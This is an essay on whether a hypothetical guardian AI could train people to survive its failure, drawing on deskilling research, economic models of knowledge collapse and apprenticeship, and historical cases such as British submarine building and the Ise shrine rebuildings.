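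*AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises twelve possible futures with AI from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. In three of them an AI protects people or rules them kindly, and each would leave people with different things to relearn if the AI failed. The "Gatekeeper" interferes only as much as it must to stop anyone from building another superintelligence, so people would still run their own farms and hospitals. The "Benevolent Dictator" openly runs society, so people would lose practice at governing as well as at running farms and hospitals. The "Protector God" hides so well that many people doubt it exists, so they would keep practising their skills but might not know how many of their mistakes it was correcting.

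E. M. Forster imagined this failure in his 1909 story *The Machine Stops*. People live underground in single rooms, and the Machine supplies their air, food and medicine. The engineers who designed it left full directions, but each of their successors learned only a portion, and nobody understands the whole. People complain about small faults and then get used to them. Eventually the Mending Apparatus, which repairs everything else, needs repair itself. By then the authorities have abolished the respirators that let people visit the surface. Very late, somebody asks the inhabitants of Sumatra to learn how the central power station in France works. The story is not evidence of what would happen, but a teaching programme would have to prevent each of these failures.

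People could also lose the ability to manage without AI when no single system is in charge. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to look after its citizens or pay for their training. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

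### Surviving its failure and doing its job

Managing without a guardian AI could mean only surviving its failure, by keeping up supplies of food, power, water and medicine and a working government. It could also mean doing the guardian's job of stopping catastrophes such as an engineered pandemic or an attack by another AI. People could learn the first without learning the second, just as a town below a dam could learn to evacuate, treat its injured and rebuild after a flood without learning how to keep the dam standing.

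| Need | What people would have to do | How they could practise beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Food | Plan planting, store seed, keep machinery and fertiliser supplied | Run some farms and a distribution network without AI every year |
| Power | Restart the grid after a total blackout | Shut down and restart an isolated section |
| Water | Treat and test it, repair pumps | Run a treatment plant by hand |
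| Medicine | Diagnose, operate, make basic drugs | Work through recorded cases and simulated operations |
| Government | Ration supplies, settle disputes, raise taxes | Leave some real decisions to officials working alone |

People could probably learn to survive the failure, because they do every job in the table now or did it until recently. Most of these jobs also give quick feedback. Most power stations need electricity to start, so engineers restart a dead grid from a few that can start without it, and they soon know whether it worked. A water engineer learns within a day or so whether the treatment killed the bacteria. Government is harder to practise because feedback is slow.

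For now, people also practise much of this work without meaning to. Margondai and colleagues cite Stanford's 2026 AI Index, in which robots succeeded at only 12 percent of real household tasks, so people still do most plumbing and wiring themselves. Goertzel's AI nanny would have a large force of robots, which might end that practice.

People may be unable to learn the guardian's job. If they could stop the dangers themselves, they would have much less need of a guardian. Go professionals reduced the average loss from their opening moves by about 30 percent after they began studying with programs, but the programs still beat them. Catastrophes are also rare, so a trainee would get almost no feedback on whether a decision had prevented one. An attack by a fast AI might also be over before a committee could meet.

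People might not need to match the guardian's abilities, though. The guardian could make their job easier before it stopped by leaving them tools such as vaccines, sensors that detect new diseases, and treaties that limit dangerous research. It could also delay dangerous technology while people's skills caught up. But people would have to maintain the sensors and enforce the treaties, and when the guardian failed, anyone could resume the research it had blocked. If it left a second AI to replace it, as Goertzel proposes, people would still depend on a machine.

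The case for a guardian AI that teaches people is therefore much stronger for survival than for protection. It depends on everyone getting patient teaching, people continuing to do the mental work that matters, regular practice without help, and some people learning enough to teach others.

### Teaching that lasts for generations

A guardian would have time for every pupil. Results from the physics tutor at Harvard and the instructor-designed tools tested at 19 universities suggest that AI can teach well when it is carefully designed. Strömberg and colleagues write that an adaptive program in India improved pupils' mathematics and Hindi in the short and long run. In trials in rural China between 2010 and 2014, computer-assisted lessons often raised achievement too, but the effects were strong only when organisers followed the protocol and closely monitored how schools used the technology,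 as a guardian presumably could in every lesson.

These studies cover far less time than the guardian would. Most of the trials tested people within hours or weeks, and the longest record, from the Chinese county, covers 30 months. Goertzel's 200 years would be 80 times as long. The Chinese pupils' losses on monthly exams stopped growing after about half a year, but their losses on entrance exams took about two years to reach their full size. The penalty for new users also shrank between 2023 and 2025, so nobody can assume the trend will continue in a straight line.

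The guardian's first pupils would have learned to farm or perform surgery before it arrived, so they would need only practice to keep up their skills. Their grandchildren would have to learn those skills from the beginning, perhaps from people who had never relied on them. No study of AI and learning has lasted long enough to cover the passing of skills from one generation to the next.

### A helper that can refuse

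Learners need to do the important mental work themselves, and a school can't guarantee that while they can easily open an unrestricted chatbot. A guardian that controlled every powerful AI could block that access at the right moment for each learner, which is the best reason to expect more from a guardian than from today's tutors.

Refusing to help conflicts with the guardian's purpose. Suppose a trainee surgeon is losing a patient whom the guardian could save. If it steps in, trainees learn that they will never have to cope alone, but if it doesn't, the patient dies for the sake of their training. People have little reason to prepare if they know they will always be rescued, and a guardian built to prevent disasters could not convincingly threaten to allow one.

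A guardian AI could convincingly refuse to help only where mistakes do little harm or can be reversed, such as in a simulator, on an isolated section of the grid, or in a first diagnosis that the AI checks before anyone acts on it. People know they are safe in those conditions, so someone who has handled a hundred simulated blackouts without panic may still panic in a real one.

Voters could also stop the teaching. Goertzel's nanny would avoid actions that a strong majority opposed, and a majority might well oppose being refused help. But people sometimes want to be kept from easy answers. In the 12-week chess course, players who had had an answer button most often chose to train with no tips at all. Citizens might likewise vote in advance for a day each month without AI, even if they would ask for help on the day.

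AI developers have little experience of building systems that withdraw their help. For *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences from 2022 to 2025 and found none on deskilling. A keyword search can miss relevant work, but finding none suggests the subject gets little attention. *Brainrot* recommends that AI systems encourage people to disengage, but notes that companies have no apparent economic reason to build this in.

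### Practice that seems pointless

Even if the guardian taught perfectly, people would have to spend years learning to do things it already did better. Kulveit and colleagues call the likely response "anticipatory disinvestment". When people expect AI to take over a task, they and their employers stop investing in the human skill, which makes them need the AI sooner. To choose ten years of surgical training over something more enjoyable, a 20-year-old would have to believe that the guardian might fail within their working lifetime, and that would be harder to believe the better it worked.

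The usual way to keep people practicing a skill is to make practice compulsory, or to make it valuable in itself, as tournaments do for chess. Compulsory practice may also matter because people's learning supports the learning of those around them.

### How shared knowledge can run down

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model a society in which a good decision needs both general knowledge and knowledge of the particular case. A doctor, for example, has to understand how diseases work and what is wrong with this patient. Case knowledge is useless without general knowledge. People who make the effort to learn gain both kinds, but their reward comes from the case knowledge. They also add to the general knowledge that everybody shares, but each person adds too little to make that alone a reason to study.

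In the basic model, AI supplies only case knowledge. More accurate advice therefore gives people less reason to learn, and the shared stock receives fewer additions. The stock also loses value as the world changes, because new diseases appear and old treatments stop working. In simplified notation, it follows this rule from one generation to the next:

1 ÷ X(next) = 1 ÷ (X + A) + d

X is the stock of general knowledge, A is what one generation's learning adds, and d is how fast the world changes. The next generation's stock is 1 ÷ (1 ÷ (X + A) + d). With the illustrative values X = 5, A = 5 and d = 0.1, the stock stays at 5. If AI halves A to 2.5, the next stock is about 4.3, and it would settle near 3.9 if A stayed at 2.5. But people who understand less also gain less from studying a case, so they study less, and A falls again.

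How far the stock falls depends on the *elasticity* of effort, which is roughly the percentage change in effort caused by a 1 percent change in its reward. If the elasticity is below 4, the stock settles at a lower level that is still above zero. If it is above 4, the stock can fall to zero, either because it started too low or because the AI is accurate enough to make zero the only possible outcome.

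The threshold is an elasticity of 4 because, when little knowledge is left, halving the stock cuts the effort needed to maintain it to a quarter. With an elasticity of 6, people cut their effort to an eighth, which isn't enough, so the stock keeps shrinking. With an elasticity of 2, they cut it only to a half, which is more than enough, so the stock recovers.

Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that a regulator could suspend AI advice until people had rebuilt their shared stock of knowledge, then permanently limit its accuracy. This is much like a guardian refusing to help for a while and then giving deliberately incomplete answers. They also find that pooling knowledge more widely always helps. Compulsory standards, such as a minimum number of years of medical training, set a minimum level of effort. The Stone Center's summary of the model, *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?*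 (2026), says that AI erodes shared knowledge in professions with such standards but does not eliminate it.

The danger is possible under the model, but how likely it is remains unclear. Kallel and El Louadi (2026) object in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* that nobody has measured the elasticity the result depends on. The nearest evidence is that questions on Stack Overflow, a public forum for programmers, fell by about a quarter relative to similar platforms in the six months after ChatGPT's release. Programmers may have stopped working through those problems, or they may have moved the same work into private chats.

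Kallel and El Louadi also reject the assumption that AI adds no general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues relax it in an extension, on the grounds that AI can make real discoveries where a computer can check the result, as in mathematics. The stock of general knowledge then never reaches zero, but more accurate advice on individual cases still lowers it. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, points out that the model has no overlapping generations, so it has no older people to teach younger ones. A guardian's programme would depend on those older people.

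The model assumes that people have to act on the AI's advice themselves, so they suffer while the AI is still running once they no longer understand enough to use it. For a guardian, this assumption matters more than the others. If a guardian carried out its own decisions, hospitals would work and harvests would come in even as general knowledge disappeared. Somebody would have to test people's knowledge directly to notice the loss.

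### Where the next teachers would come from

People learn much practical knowledge from more experienced colleagues, and AI may remove the experts' reason to teach it. In *The AI Becker problem*, published on Silicon Continent, the economist Luis Garicano argues that firms are reluctant to pay for general training because a rival can hire the trained employee. Juniors pay for it instead by doing routine work for less than it is worth. A law firm can bill a first-year associate's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour. If AI reviews the contracts, juniors lose the work that paid for their training.

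Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, work out when this bargain survives. This depends on one ratio, which in a later version of the paper is the output of a fully trained graduate divided by that of a novice who knows just enough to beat the AI. If the ratio is above *e*, about 2.72, training stays at least as profitable as it was before AI. If it is below *e*, training gets shorter, and further progress in AI can end it altogether.

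A simplified version of the bargain shows where *e* comes from. Suppose an apprentice works for nothing for T years, can leave at any time with whatever they have learned, and discounts future income at a rate r of 10 percent a year. The master must release knowledge just fast enough that staying is always as good as leaving. After t years, the apprentice's output as a share of a graduate's therefore has to be

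e^(−r(T − t))

The master keeps that output, which has a total value of T × e^(−rT) at the start of training. This value is largest when T = 1 ÷ r, or ten years if r is 0.1, and the apprentice then begins at 1/e, or 37 percent, of a graduate's output. An AI that produces less than that has no effect on training. If the AI can produce half of a graduate's output, the ratio of the graduate's output to the AI's is 2, and an apprentice below the halfway mark is no use to the master. Training then lasts ln 2 ÷ 0.1, or 6.9 years. At a ratio of 1.25 it lasts 2.2 years, and at a ratio of 1 there is no training.

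AI can also make experts more productive, so the practice of juniors trading work for training won't necessarily fail in every occupation. Still, Kellogg Insight (2026) reports that in the jobs most exposed to generative AI, hiring has fallen for beginners but not for experienced workers. If a guardian AI outperformed every graduate, no junior could offer useful work in exchange for training.

Training would still be possible, because somebody else could pay for it. Armies train people for wars they hope not to fight, and a guardian with abundant resources could pay surgeons to train surgeons. Money alone may not be enough for skills that people can't fully write down. Enrique Ide's *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) studies how technology changes who learns from whom. Acemoglu and colleagues summarise the danger in his model, which is that firms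 automate beginners' tasks and beginners then miss the work alongside experts through which such skills pass on. A guardian would have to preserve those jobs even though it didn't need anyone to do them.

### Stars, submarines and a shrine

In the late 1990s, the US Naval Academy cut its full course in celestial navigation, finding a ship's position from the sun and stars, because satellite navigation was easier and far more accurate. In 2015 the academy brought back short lessons, partly because an enemy might jam or attack the satellites. Reviving the skill was fairly easy because textbooks and sextants still existed, the US Merchant Marine Academy had kept teaching the subject, and one officer with a few instruments can do the whole job.

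Building nuclear submarines takes thousands of people with different skills, and Britain found it much harder to resume building them after a gap. Work on the Vanguard class wound down at the Barrow shipyard in the 1990s. Almost eight years passed between laying the keel of the last Vanguard boat, in 1993, and the first Astute-class keel, in 2001, and the yard shed thousands of workers, including experienced designers. The first Astute boats ran about five years late and more than £1 billion over budget. The gap in building was one cause, along with new design software and an unrealistic original price. Britain got help from Electric Boat, an American submarine builder whose staff had stayed in practice.

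Both recoveries relied on outsiders who had kept the skill. If a guardian AI served the whole world and everyone lost the same skills, there would be no outsiders like Electric Boat to ask for help.

At Ise, one of Japan's most sacred Shinto shrines, carpenters rebuild the main buildings every 20 years, and other craftspeople remake the treasures inside. The custom dates from the seventh century. The latest rebuilding finished in 2013 and the next is due in 2033. The interval lets a carpenter work on one rebuilding as a beginner, lead the next and advise on a third. The work is wasteful as construction, since the old buildings are still sound, but its religious meaning gives people a reason to do it. A reason like this may be what people would need most to keep practising skills under a guardian AI.

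Ise also shows that a tradition can survive an interruption. Civil wars stopped the rebuilding for more than a century in the 1400s and 1500s, and it later resumed, presumably because carpenters had kept building other shrines. But timber construction has changed slowly and needs few suppliers. A factory that makes insulin or transformers depends on other factories, which have suppliers of their own, so a team that knew every step of its own work could still fail because it couldn't get a valve.

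### A programme in six steps

A guardian that set out to make people able to survive its failure might proceed like this.

1. **Choose the skills.** Planners would start with whatever kills people soonest when it stops, such as clean water, and then rank skills by how hard they are to recover. A skill like celestial navigation can survive in books and a few classrooms. One like submarine building needs a working team all the time, and planners would have to include its suppliers.
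2. **Choose the people.** Nobody can learn everything. Everyone might learn first aid and how to store water safely, while complete teams in several regions learned to run grids, farms and hospitals. Each team would need members of different ages, and no region should hold the only team for an essential job.
3. **Teach.** The guardian would show beginners how to do a task and then have them do it. Before qualifying, trainees would have to teach a beginner without the guardian's help. Human teachers would keep a paper copy of the course, written so that someone could follow it with no AI to explain it.
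4. **Withdraw.** The guardian would reduce its help on announced dates, first in simulators and then in parts of real systems where people could undo a mistake. Teams would go on doing some of the real work permanently, since their skills would fade if they handed it back.
5. **Drill.** Some drills would be unannounced. They would also have to vary in length, because a one-day drill tests what people remember, while a month without the guardian would show whether they could get spare parts. The rate at which each skill fades would set the interval between refreshers, and for team skills the interval would also have to let old and new members overlap, as at Ise.
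6. **Measure.** People would set and mark the tests themselves, since a faulty guardian might also misjudge its pupils. They would report survival skills separately from any attempt to do the guardian's own job, because a good score on the former says little about the latter.

Each step up to drilling has some support from trials, cockpit studies or the three historical cases. Nobody has tried the steps together, and withdrawal is the weakest one because it requires a protector to let people run real risks.

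### How many people to test

Measurement has to be large enough to detect a slow decline. Suppose 80 percent of the population can purify water without help, and the planners want to know if the share drops to 75 percent. They test a fresh random sample in each round. They accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real fall of that size. The number of people needed in each round is

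n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.80 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.25] ÷ (0.80 − 0.75)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of detection. The calculation gives 7.84 × 0.3475 ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,100 people. To track five skills in ten regions, with a separate sample for each skill in each region, the planners would need about 55,000 people per round. Even if nothing had changed, two or three of those 50 comparisons would probably show a significant difference by chance, so a single alarm should lead to a retest.

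Smaller changes take far larger samples to detect. A fall from 80 to 78 percent takes about 6,500 people per round, and a fall from 80 to 79 percent takes about 25,500. If the share of competent people fell by one point a year, planners who tested 1,100 people each year and compared the result only with the previous year's would usually see nothing unusual, even as the share fell from 80 to 70 percent over a decade. They should also compare each round with the first.

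Random samples work for skills that individuals have, such as purifying water. But only one team, or a few, would restart a national grid, so planners have to judge those teams by their drills. Ten successes in ten drills are limited evidence, because a team with a true success rate of 74 percent would manage that about one time in 20. By the same reasoning, 20 successes in a row would rule out only success rates below about 86 percent.
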